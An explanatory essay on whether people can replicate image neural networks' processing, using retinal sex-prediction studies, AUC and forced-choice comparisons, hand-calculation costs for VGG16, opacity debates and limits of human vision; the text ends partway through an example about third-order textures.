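# Can people replicate what neural networks do on perceptual tasks?

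## What would count as a person replicating a network's processing?

Neural networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, far more accurately than guessing would. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), 26 ophthalmologists without training in the task looked at pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman. They picked out the man's eye 51.62% of the time, about what guessing would give (50%).

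Psychologists and neuroscientists have more often asked whether networks do what human vision does, and can therefore serve as models of it, than whether people can do what networks do. The distinctions they drew also apply to the second question. A person might give the same answers as the network, base those answers on the same marks on the retina, or carry out the same operations in the same order. An experiment that settles whether a person does one of these can leave the others open.

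### How an image network works

An image network is a neural network that turns an image into a label, a score or a description. It is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that a computer applies to the numbers in an image file. Each point of a digital photograph, or pixel, has three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. The network in Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, takes in colour photographs of the retina, called fundus photographs, that measure 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per picture.

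The basic operation uses a filter, a small grid of weights, often three by three. The computer lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that lies on it, and adds up the nine products. Take a grey photograph, with one number per pixel, and a patch of it that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

```
    patch             filter
 10   10   80      -1    0    1
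 10   10   80      -2    0    2
 10   10   80      -1    0    1
```

The left column contributes −10 − 20 − 10 = −40, the middle column contributes 0, and the right column contributes 80 + 160 + 80 = 320, so the sum is 280. On a patch where all nine pixels are 10, the products cancel and the sum is 0. The filter gives a large number at an edge where brightness rises from left to right, and zero where brightness is uniform. The computer slides the filter along one pixel at a time and repeats the sum, and the results form a new grid that shows where such edges lie. The weights are from the Sobel operator, a standard edge detector. In 2023, Delavari and colleagues used it outside their network to measure how sharply the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) stands out from its surroundings.

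Each layer of a network applies many filters to the same input, producing many maps. A simple rule then usually turns every negative sum into zero. Without a rule of this kind, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The next layer's filters slide over the maps instead of the photograph. The network also shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. A number deep in the network therefore depends on a wide area of the retina and on a combination of edges, curves and colours that may have no name. VGG16, the design used in both Delavari studies, has sixteen layers with weights. Near the end, it has reduced the picture to 4,096 numbers. The last layer forms two weighted sums of these, one for "male" and one for "female", which the computer can convert into a score between 0 and 1.

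A computer sets the weights automatically during training. They start as random numbers or, in the retinal networks just described, as the weights of a network already trained on everyday photographs. The computer runs labelled images through the network and measures how far its scores are from the labels. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. In the 2025 study, the researchers trained the network for 102 passes through 2,071 photographs, adjusting only the last layer during the first two passes. They then tested it on 448 photographs not used in training.

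The network is trained only to make fewer errors on the labels. Nothing in this training favours features that an ophthalmologist would recognise, where a feature is a pattern in the image, or the network's internal response to it, that affects the output. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) note in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that deep networks largely do without features designed by people. The researchers therefore have a complete record of the arithmetic but no description, in terms of vessels or discs, of what distinguishes the two groups of eyes.

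### Same answers, same evidence, same steps

In output replication, a person gives the same answers as the network, by any method. In evidence replication, the person reaches those answers from the same features of the image. In procedure replication, the person carries out the same sequence of operations. Someone who did this would also use the network's evidence and give its answers, but a person can give the same answers from different evidence, or use the same evidence in a different procedure.

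A person can give the same answers as a network while using different evidence. Suppose every card in a pack carries either a red circle or a blue square. If one person sorts the pack by colour and another by shape, they will agree on every card, but they would disagree about a red square. The same could happen with photographs of eyes. If the men's eyes in some collection had both longer blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, a viewer could match the network's answers by looking at the vessels while the network's output depended on the darkness.

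Two people can use the same evidence but follow different steps. Suppose the task is to say whether the left half of a picture has more white pixels than the right. One person counts the white pixels in each half and compares the totals. Another crosses off one white pixel on the left for each one on the right until one side runs out. Both methods depend on the same pixels and give the same answer for every picture. But with 500 white pixels on the left and two on the right, the first person makes 502 counts and the second crosses off only two pairs. While a difference in evidence always shows up in the answers if the experimenter finds the right image, a difference in procedure may never do so, and the experimenter has to look for it in the time taken, the kinds of error, or the workings themselves.

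Replicating a network's outputs also means reproducing its mistakes. A doctor who read the patient's sex from the file would be right more often than the network, and so would fail to replicate its outputs. A person can also match the network's accuracy without giving the same answers. If each gets 75% of the images right but they make their mistakes on different images, they will disagree on half of them.

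A person can do any of this unaided, just by looking, or with aids such as paper, measurement, image processing or instruction. A doctor who glances at a fundus photograph and gives the same answer as the network has replicated its output unaided. If the network's score depends on the length of the vessels, a doctor who traces them with software and compares their total length with a cut-off comes close to aided evidence replication.

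These distinctions are older than image networks. David Marr, who worked on the theory of vision in the 1970s, divided the explanation of a mind or machine into three levels. The computational level describes what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. An abacus and a cash register both add, so they match at the computational level, but they use different steps and materials. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson proposed parallel divisions for models of human thought.

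Output replication means that the person and the network match at Marr's computational level, at least on the images tested, since no experiment covers every possible image. Procedure replication means that they match at the algorithmic level. Marr's implementation level doesn't matter here, because brains and chips are made of different materials. Evidence replication doesn't correspond to any of Marr's levels. It concerns which parts of the input the answer depends on, and an experimenter can investigate that without knowing the algorithm, by altering the image and observing how the answer changes.

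Pylyshyn supplied the other pair of terms, weak and strong equivalence. His *Computation and cognition* (1980) examines the intuition that computers and human organisms are deeply alike, in that rules acting on symbolic representations correctly describe the behaviour of both. If thinking is computation in that literal sense, a model of a thinker has to do more than behave like one. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence requires them to run the same program, and a contributor to a University of Southampton discussion thread on Pylyshyn adds that the details of the hardware are irrelevant. Output replication is therefore weak equivalence between a person and a network on the images in question, and procedure replication is strong equivalence.

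The strong kind also requires a decision about what counts as a single step. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, uses the word "architecture" for the basic operations built into an information processor, from which everything else it does is composed. Multiplying 37 by 80 is one such operation for a chip but takes several steps for a person with a pencil. Whether the two have followed the same procedure depends on whether the description stops at "multiply" or breaks multiplication into smaller steps, and Marr's levels provide no rule for where to stop.

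### What a failure shows

The score of 51.62% supports the claim that ophthalmologists do not do this now. It does not establish that nobody could do it after training, or that no human mind could do it at all. Korot and colleagues write that retina specialists "cannot readily perform this task", which describes present skill, but elsewhere they write that it is impossible for humans to match deep learning's ability to integrate patterns from billions of pixel-level variations. Their experiments scored a network and did not test any human viewers, so the second statement is a conjecture.

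Cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance helps keep such claims apart. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected the distinction. People and machines can perform alike for different underlying reasons, which is a common complaint about accuracy scores. They can also perform differently despite similar competence, because something superficial hinders one of them.

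His examples are creatures whose abilities psychologists had misjudged, or might have misjudged. Babies drop their toys without seeming to consider that they will fall. But when experimenters used puppet shows, which babies can watch without having to control their hands, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised, so they knew more about gravity than their handling of toys had shown. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky is the contrary case. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because he didn't need to speak, his failure was much better evidence of a missing competence, though one animal taught in one way cannot settle the matter for a species.

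Firestone was mainly concerned with machines that fail to behave like people, but his distinction between what people show and what they know also applies to the retinal case, where people fail to behave like a machine. Haste and vague instructions are poor explanations for the ophthalmologists' failure, because Delavari and colleagues left each pair of photographs on the screen until the viewer answered, over 100 trials, and the only possible answers were the two images. More probably, the doctors lacked the relevant knowledge. But people who lack knowledge may be able to acquire it. Firestone's own example of missing competence is an English speaker who does not understand Mandarin, and English speakers can learn Mandarin. His distinction therefore needs a third category for what people could come to know. The same ophthalmologists improved markedly after about fifteen minutes of instruction,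 so people can learn to do better than chance on this task. When Delavari and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ophthalmologists cannot detect sex above chance, that was true only of ophthalmologists without this training.

The claim that no human mind could replicate a network's processing needs an argument from some limit that people cannot get around. Low scores cannot establish it, however many people produce them, because one successful learner would refute it. Korot and colleagues suggest a possible limit. Their network lost only some of its accuracy on photographs that specialists had judged too poor to grade, and they suggest that it was sensitive to slight variations in brightness that people probably cannot tell apart. They may well be right about the eye, but software can increase faint contrasts until anyone can see them. Firestone remarks of a similar case that someone interested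 in information processing is interested in the mind's part of it and not the eye's. A limit of eyesight therefore bears on unaided replication, but an obstacle that ruled out every human mind would have to remain even when people used such aids.

### Setting a viewer's score beside a network's

The ophthalmologists chose the correct image from a pair 51.62% of the time, while researchers usually report a network's success as an AUC. The two measures are comparable only because of a theorem.

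Accuracy is the share of images that a person or network labels correctly. A network's accuracy depends on the threshold, the score above which the researcher counts an image as "male". Suppose a network gives three men's eyes the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three women's eyes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, it gets four of the six right, or 67%. With the threshold at 0.35, the same network gets five right, or 83%.

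The AUC removes the threshold. It is the chance that the network scores a random positive case, here a man's eye, above a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(man's score > woman's score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

The example has nine pairs of a man's eye with a woman's. The man's eye has the higher score in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the woman's scores 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A network that scored images at random would get 0.5.

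AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The ROC plots the share of men's eyes above the threshold against the share of women's eyes above it, as the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom. Each time the threshold passes a woman's eye, the curve moves one step to the right, at a height equal to the share of men's eyes already above the threshold. The area is the average of these heights, which in the example are 2/3, 1 and 1, so it is 8/9 again. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* gives the general derivation, with an integral in place of the average. The area equals the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, whatever the shape of the two distributions of scores.

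In a two-alternative forced choice, a viewer ranks a pair of images by saying which one belongs to the named class. Micheyl and Dai (2008) state in *A general area theorem for the same–different paradigm* that the area under the ROC curve equals the proportion of forced choices that an unbiased observer gets right. The result goes back to David Green and John Swets in the 1960s. A viewer whose impressions of maleness matched the six scores above, and who always chose the image with the stronger impression, would be right on eight pairs in nine.

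Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked through the equivalence for radiologists. A single reader rated brain scans from 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of the 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, the reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,642, or 89.3%, counting ties as half. This is exactly the area under the reader's ROC curve with its points joined by straight lines. The reader never saw two scans side by side, so the calculation uses the separate ratings to reconstruct which scan he or she would have chosen.

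The equivalence assumes an unbiased viewer. If the viewer with the six impressions favours the left-hand image, as if adding 0.25 to whatever appears there, they judge all nine pairs correctly when the man's eye is on the left but only five when it is on the right. Their score drops from 89% to 78%, although they are no less sensitive to the difference between the eyes. The equivalence also assumes that an image makes the same impression next to another as it does alone. *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided* reports an experiment that relies on the equivalence, and accordingly claims it only "for reasonable assumptions".

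A network's accuracy cannot substitute for its AUC. Korot and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%, and the better network in the 2025 study by Delavari and colleagues has an AUC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 69%. A viewer who scored 72% in a forced choice on the same photographs would look better than the Delavari network if compared with its accuracy, but would be slightly worse, because a forced-choice score should be compared with the AUC.

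The photographs have to be comparable too. The network that Delavari and colleagues trained in 2023 reached an AUC of 0.658 on test images from a public collection and 0.728 on images from a Vancouver hospital. The ophthalmologists' 51.62% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.52, which is below the 95% confidence interval for the network's weaker result (lower bound 0.611). The gap would look three times as wide if the ophthalmologists were compared with the 0.93 of Korot and colleagues instead of 0.658, but that figure comes from a different network and from photographs in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, which the Vancouver experiment did not use.

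## Could a person carry out a network's calculation step by step?

The ophthalmologists who scored 51.62% saw only the photographs. Suppose one of them instead had the 150,528 numbers in an image file, a printed list of the network's weights, a pencil and as much paper as she wanted. Almost all the operations are school arithmetic, and if she did them in the right order, she would get the network's score for that eye.

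### The human computer

In 1936 a "computer" was still a person who calculated for a living. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) wanted to define exactly which numbers a definite method can produce, and he began by describing how such a person works on squared paper. She reads a few symbols at a time, from a finite stock. Her next act depends only on those symbols and her state of mind, and Turing allowed her a finite number of states because human memory is limited. In each small step, she changes a symbol, shifts her attention to a nearby square, or passes into another state of mind. A machine that does the same is now called a Turing machine.

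He also gave a version that does not rely on states of mind. The person may stop at any point and forget all about the work, provided that she leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the paper together determine the next step, so someone else could take over.

*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* summarizes Turing's claim as saying that his machines can do whatever a person can do by a definite method. The argument about networks depends on the converse, that a person can do whatever the machine does. This is much easier to show than Turing's claim, because he built the machine from steps that a clerk can take. Such a machine can compute anything that a chip running an image network computes. Long decimals don't prevent a clerk from reproducing the calculation, because the chip keeps each number to a fixed number of digits, and a clerk who rounds by the same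 rule and adds in the same order will get the same digits.

### 4,900 years for one photograph

VGG16, the design behind the retinal networks of Delavari and colleagues, is large but easy to cost. *PASCAL* (2025), a paper on converting image networks into a more economical form, has a count for each layer, where one step is a multiplication plus the addition of the result to a running total. In the first layer, 64 filters each visit 224 × 224 positions. Each filter covers three by three pixels in three colours, so a visit takes 27 steps:

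224 × 224 × 27 × 64 = 86,704,128 steps

The second layer's filters run over 64 maps instead of three colours, and that layer takes 1,849,688,064 steps. The whole network takes 15,470,264,320. *ExPAN(N)D* (2020), a paper on hardware for neural networks, gives the total as 15.5 billion, with 138 million weights. Both figures are for the standard version, which sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. The retinal version has two classes, but this saves only four million steps.

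At ten seconds a step, a person working without rest would take about 4,900 years to process one photograph. Ten seconds is optimistic for a long multiplication on paper, and at a minute a step, the work would take over 29,000 years. Sums within a layer do not depend on one another, so a team could share them. About 21,500 clerks, working eight hours a day for 250 days at ten seconds a step, would finish one photograph in a year. If they made one slip in every 10,000 steps, about 1.5 million steps would be wrong. A lone clerk working without rest at ten seconds a step would need 2.2 million years for the 448 test photographs. Training requires 102 passes through 2,071 photographs, or more than 211,000 runs of the network, which would take the same clerk about a billion years, not counting the calculations that adjust the weights.

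### What the clerk would know

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself carrying out a computer program by hand. He sits in a locked room with baskets of Chinese characters, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He follows the rules to match the characters and pushes other characters back, and the rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle argued that he would still understand no Chinese. Since he would have done everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

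The clerk with the retinal network knows even less about what she is calculating. She can do the arithmetic without knowing that the numbers come from an eye, or from a picture at all. She ends up with two numbers, and she knows that one of them stands for "male" only because someone has written the word beside it. She has achieved procedure replication, with aids, but she has not noticed any of the features on which her answer depends. If the length of the blood vessels drove the score, she could not tell, and if someone showed her another photograph, she would have to guess or repeat the whole calculation.

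Searle's critics answered that he is only one part of the room. The whole room, including the rule book and paper, might understand Chinese although he does not, much as a brain understands although no single neuron does. He replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what the characters meant. Some critics responded that his head would then hold two minds, one of which understood Chinese without the other knowing. This dispute matters a great deal for whether machines can understand, but much less here, because the critics can grant that the man himself knows no Chinese. Similarly, the clerk in the retinal room does not detect the patient's sex, even if the room as a whole does.

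Other critics proposed giving the program a camera and limbs to connect its symbols with the things they stand for. Searle objected that the camera would only deliver more symbols. But the proposal has some merit for the clerk, because she can already see. If she had the photograph beside her sums and marked where on the retina each large number came from, she could compare the numbers with the picture and might begin to learn what the filters respond to. The calculation itself doesn't require this comparison.

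The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that the story leaves out the scale of the work, and that intuitions about a man with a rule book may not carry over to a program of realistic size. The figure of 4,900 years supports his point about scale, and it is a reason to distrust confident claims about what the whole process lacks. But the conclusion about the clerk rests on her instructions, which never have her look at an eye, rather than on an intuition about the whole process.

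### Following the steps and understanding them

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty with computer simulations before deep networks became common. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process "epistemically opaque" to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the ones that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to the agent if and only if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know them all. Learning can remove ordinary opacity, but in the essential kind, according to San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, the agent's capacities set a minimum level of opacity that learning cannot reduce.

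Humphreys held that most simulations are opaque in the essential sense. Computational science had given people methods that "transcend our own abilities", and they now had to work out how to understand and evaluate them. He called one version of the argument that a person could in principle do the whole calculation by hand "a philosophical fantasy". He acknowledged that people ran the first versions of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation and of Conway's Game of Life by hand, but almost no later simulation is small enough for that. He cared about what people can do in practice because a prediction has to arrive before the event. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless, as would a diagnosis that took 4,900 years.

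Humphreys's definition is stricter than his evidence supports. The definition concerns what an agent's nature makes impossible, but his evidence is that the computations are too fast and complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce "in practice". A limited lifespan is plausibly part of human nature, and a clerk working for eighty years without sleep would finish less than 2% of the calculation for one photograph. But a succession of clerks handing on notes could continue past any one lifetime. It is also unclear that every multiplication counts as a relevant element. Humphreys observes that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to include, and someone who trusts the chip to multiply has far fewer elements to know.

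The blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases his idea as the decision-maker's inability to survey the steps in time, which makes the ignorance a practical matter. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that the size of a program, rather than its speed, prevents people from checking it by hand. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but anyone can read the log afterwards. The two accounts are compatible, since a log that takes several lifetimes to read can't be checked before a decision is due.

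Creel also argues that even if hand-checking were feasible, a person might not understand how the steps interact to produce the result, or how much each contributed. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. The clerk ends up with an exceptionally full record of one run, but no rule such as "longer vessels raise the score".

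The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, "in reasonable time", step through every calculation needed for a prediction. VGG16 fails this test because the calculations would take a person thousands of years. Creel objects that even passing the test would show too little, because a person might trace one easy path through a program, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, and know nothing about the rest. This objection is weaker for an image network, which puts every photograph through the same sequence of calculations. But a person who has traced one photograph still cannot say what the network will output for the next, which is what researchers ask people to predict in forward simulation experiments.

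### Which property makes a network opaque?

The computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard divides the problem differently, into two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from the training data. Søgaard considers five properties that people have blamed for opacity: networks are large, they work with continuous quantities, they are nonlinear, their internal numbers have no assigned meaning, and training adjusts their weights a little at a time on batches of data in a random order.

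He tests each of these properties by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent. If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity. One such transparent model is a small decision tree, a chain of if-then questions, that sorts red cylinders and blue boxes into one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders into the other.

Nonlinearity does not pass the test. The small tree is already nonlinear, and so are rules of the kind that networks use between layers. For example, one rule might replace x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leave it alone, and the next might multiply the result by 4 and add 3 if that result is above 15. A person can work out that inputs up to 15 come out unchanged, those above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and larger ones become 12x + 19. A hundred such rules would be hard to follow, but Søgaard replies that the difficulty would then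 come from how many there are. He makes the same argument about numbers without an assigned meaning. Physicists multiply mass by velocity and call the product momentum, and a network's internal number that combined two inputs would be no harder to understand, whereas one that combines thousands is hard to understand because of how many inputs it combines.

Size does produce inference-opacity. No reader could follow a tree with a million nested questions. Søgaard argues that a model which adds up separate evidence from each word of a film review can also be opaque in this way, even though a reader can go through the words one at a time. "These eight words outweigh these four" is an explanation, but with thousands of words of comparable weight, there may be no shorter list that settles the matter, and nobody can keep the full list in mind. Size does not produce training-opacity, because each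 number in a model of this kind is a simple statistic of the data, however many numbers there are.

Training in small batches produces training-opacity, at least where nothing guarantees that different orders of the training data lead to the same result. Even a network with only two weights would have it, because each weight results from a long series of small corrections. But this kind of training cannot be what makes the finished network hard to read. By an extremely unlikely coincidence, a network's random starting weights could equal the weights of a fully trained network. The two networks would then be equally opaque to anyone inspecting them, although only one had been trained.

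Søgaard also suggests that no small model is inference-opaque. He admits he has no proof that size is the only source of this opacity, and he doesn't define "small" with a number. His test relies on his own judgement of whether a model seems opaque, rather than on measurements of what readers can do. His result that size is a source of opacity is the most convincing part, since it requires only that human memory is limited, which Turing also assumed.

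### Small and compressed networks

Only size can prevent a person from doing a network's calculation by hand. A network with 30 internal units and ten outputs that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 steps per image. At ten seconds a step, a patient person could finish an image in about 66 hours, which is less than two working weeks. The network would still be much too big for that person to take in, because it has 23,820 weights to make sense of.

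Compressing the network might not save the clerk much time. Engineers can often remove 19 of every 20 weights from a network with little loss of accuracy, but VGG16 would still have about seven million. Its last three layers hold about 124 million of the original 138 million weights but account for less than 1% of the steps, because filters in the earlier layers reuse each weight at every position in the image. Removing those three layers altogether would save her about forty years out of 4,900.

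Engineers can also train a small network to copy the answers of a large one. A person who ran the small network by hand would replicate the large network's outputs wherever the two agreed, but she would be following the small network's procedure, which may not rely on the same evidence.

### Opacity that no person's limits explain

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to accounts like Humphreys's because they trace opacity to a person's shortcomings, such as a lack of skill or the limits of human nature. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from these shortcomings or change with them, and so needs another explanation.

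Human limits may not explain all opacity. Creel describes how cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. No reader of the program, however gifted, would find the error there. Information about a network's training may also be missing for everyone, if the laboratory does not keep the order in which its computer drew the training images. These cases do not affect the clerk's task, because she needs only the weights and the pixel values, and the laboratory has both in full.

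### Control without following every step

For some purposes, scientists may not need to follow the calculation. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, replies to Humphreys's later writings, which extend his worry from simulations to neural networks. Ratti borrows from a debate about who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do, and argues that scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it meets two conditions. "Tracking" requires the method's behavior to meet standards that the scientific community accepts. "Tracing" requires at least one scientist to be able to explain, in the discipline's own terms, how the result came about. For example, a biologist who copies DNA with a standard laboratory reaction can check each stage against current benchmarks and explain how the final product arose.

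Ratti grants that opacity weakens this control, but only for certain goals. In cancer genomics, a large network is a poor basis for explaining how a tumour develops, because researchers cannot translate the relations among its parts into relations among genes and proteins. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also decide what data to collect, what counts as a representative sample, and whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. He adds that the technology also restricts these choices. For example, a model with billions of weights may be too expensive to adjust in full, so its users have to choose which part to adjust.

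This is a good answer to the fear that people have lost all control over such systems, but it does not bring anyone closer to replicating one. A scientist can test a network's classes against laboratory results without knowing what in the images led to them. Ratti's own example of lost control also shows a limit of such checks, since a network may label scans as cancerous because of non-medical information in the image. In the retinal case, comparing the network's classifications with the patients' recorded sex shows how often the network is right, but not whether its score depends on the vessels or on some trace of the camera.

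## How does human vision differ from an image network?

The clerk could reproduce the network's answer because she worked from the numbers in the image file. Someone looking at the photograph doesn't get those numbers. A screen turns them into light, the eye samples the light, and the brain keeps only part of what the eye sends it. Simple tools such as magnification can undo the losses on the screen and in the eye. The losses in the brain are harder to undo, because a tool helps with them only if it does some of the network's computation for the viewer.

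### From the screen to the eye

VGG16 applies its filters at the same resolution across all 224 by 224 pixels. A human eye has sharp vision only at the fovea, a small pit in the retina that covers about two degrees of the view, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Ten degrees away, the finest detail a person can make out is about five times as coarse. If a photograph fills a square 20 degrees wide, the fovea covers less than 1% of it. People compensate by moving their eyes about three times a second, so a viewer with enough time can bring every part of the picture onto the fovea. Zooming in spreads fine detail over more of the retina, so the viewer can see any given pixel, but never all of them sharply at once.

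An image network receives different numbers for two neighbouring pixels of slightly different brightness, even when a person can't see the difference. Vision scientists measure what people can see by lowering the contrast of a striped pattern until the viewer can't distinguish it from plain grey. Repeating the test with wider and narrower stripes gives the contrast sensitivity curve. In good light, people do best at around three to five pairs of stripes per degree of visual angle, where they can detect a contrast of about half a percent. They do worse with much broader stripes and with finer ones, and beyond about 50 pairs per degree the stripes look grey at any contrast. In a file with 256 levels of brightness, a step from 128 to 129 is close to the limit of visibility at the best width and invisible at many others.

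Software can remove most of this difference. Contrast stretching might spread levels 120 to 130 over the whole range from black to white, so that a step of one level becomes about 25. Magnifying the picture helps with stripes that are too fine, and shrinking it helps with changes that are too gradual. Medical scans often have 4,096 levels, more than an ordinary screen can show, but a radiologist can view them one range at a time. But contrast stretching also magnifies random noise, so a difference much smaller than the noise stays hard to see at any setting.

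### Crowding, attention and memory

A letter that a person can easily read in the corner of the eye becomes unreadable when other letters are close to it. This effect, called crowding, occurs when the neighbours are within about half the distance between the letter and the point of gaze. Enlarging the whole picture doesn't help if the viewer keeps looking at the same point, because both distances grow together. Looking straight at the letter or covering its neighbours does help. *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural Texture Appearance* (2015) notes that researchers have successfully described crowded displays with summary statistics, which are measurements that the visual system combines over a region, losing most of the information about where each thing was. Image networks also combine measurements over regions, but training adjusts which measurements they keep.

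People also miss things that they look at directly. Harvard Medicine's *The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention, and his colleagues asked radiologists to count cancerous nodules in five sets of lung scans. The last set included a pasted-in picture of a gorilla about 48 times as large as the nodules, yet 83% of the radiologists missed it, including some whose eyes had landed on it. Wolfe distinguishes two pathways in vision. One takes in the colours, orientations and layout of a whole scene, but people need the other, which handles only one or two items at a time, to see which bar of a red and green plus sign is red.

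Image networks have no such bottleneck. Many current ones are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches, typically 16 pixels square. Each layer updates the numbers for every patch using a weighted mixture of the numbers for all the patches. A photograph 224 pixels square has 196 patches, so each layer makes at least 196 × 196 = 38,416 comparisons. Engineers call this operation "attention", but unlike human attention, it covers all the patches at once. Some multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, can also do something closer to human eye movements. For example, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, can crop and enlarge part of a picture and then process the result.

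Tools can reduce the effects of limited attention. Radiologists often compare a patient's old and new scans side by side, but people are surprisingly bad at noticing differences this way. According to Harvard Medicine, Wolfe and colleagues found that viewers detect more changes if the two images alternate in the same place. Most people can also keep only about four separate items in working memory, whereas VGG16's first layer produces 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 numbers, all available to the next layer. Writing the numbers on paper removes the storage limit but takes time, as it did for the clerk.

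### Fixed stages and fitted filters

Signals in a standard image network run one way, from the pixels to the score. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, contrasted this with the considerable evidence that signals in the brain also return from later areas to earlier ones, particularly when attention is involved. What a person expects or looks for can therefore change how the early areas respond. Vision transformers also mostly run one way, so the contrast still applies to designs newer than those Yuille and Liu had in mind. No viewing aid removes this difference, though a very short exposure leaves less time for feedback. To follow the network's one-way procedure, a person would have to do its arithmetic on paper.

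Training can change any filter in an image network, including those in the first layer. Adults cannot do the same to their primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Each V1 neuron responds mainly to edges and stripes at a particular orientation. In *Representation of naturalistic image structure in the primate visual cortex*, Movshon and Simoncelli (2015) found that V1 neurons are relatively insensitive to the statistical information in textures modelled on natural images. A computer can supply a missing filter by applying it to the photograph and displaying the result, but only if someone knows which filter to apply.

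Because a network's filters are fitted to one collection of pictures, they may fail on another. Yuille and Liu cite a network trained to detect everyday objects. Its average precision in finding a sofa (a score that reaches 1 when it makes no errors) varied from 0.1 to 1.0 with the camera angle. Labelled images are no longer as necessary as they were when Yuille and Liu wrote that almost all deep networks needed them. Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, learned its filters from about 1.7 billion images without labels.

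A person can sometimes study as many examples as a network was trained on. The same Harvard Medicine article describes CXR Lung-Risk, a network trained on chest X-rays from more than 40,000 people to estimate a person's risk of developing lung cancer years later. At ten seconds each, a radiologist could view 40,000 X-rays in about 111 hours. The network's training data also included which people later developed cancer. A radiologist rarely learns this in ordinary practice, but a teaching program could tell her.

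People can see every pixel in a picture and still miss a relation among the pixels, as experiments on texture have shown. Michael Lu, a radiologist who helped to develop CXR Lung-Risk, doubts that it is superhuman and says "there's nothing on the images that a human couldn't see." With magnification and contrast stretching, that is close to true of any single pixel, but not always of relations among pixels.

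### Textures that people can barely tell apart

In 1962 Bela Julesz published a study of which textures people can tell apart without effort. *Textures as Probes of Visual Processing* (Victor, Conte and Chubb, 2017) traces a field of research to that study. The field classifies textures by their image statistics, many of which are averages over the picture. A first-order statistic, such as mean brightness, requires looking at one point at a time. A second-order statistic, such as how often a pixel matches the one to its right, requires looking at two points at once. Julesz conjectured that people can separate two textures effortlessly only if they differ in first-order or second-order statistics.

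He soon found exceptions himself. For instance, closed shapes can stand out from open ones even when the two textures have the same first-order and second-order statistics. But researchers also found large classes of higher-order statistics that do not help people separate textures.

A simple rule produces a texture with only third-order structure. Write 1 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one, and fill the top row and left column at random. Then make each remaining pixel white if exactly one of two neighbours, the pixel above and the pixel to the left, is white:

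```
1 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 0
1 1 1 0 0
1 0 1 1 1
```

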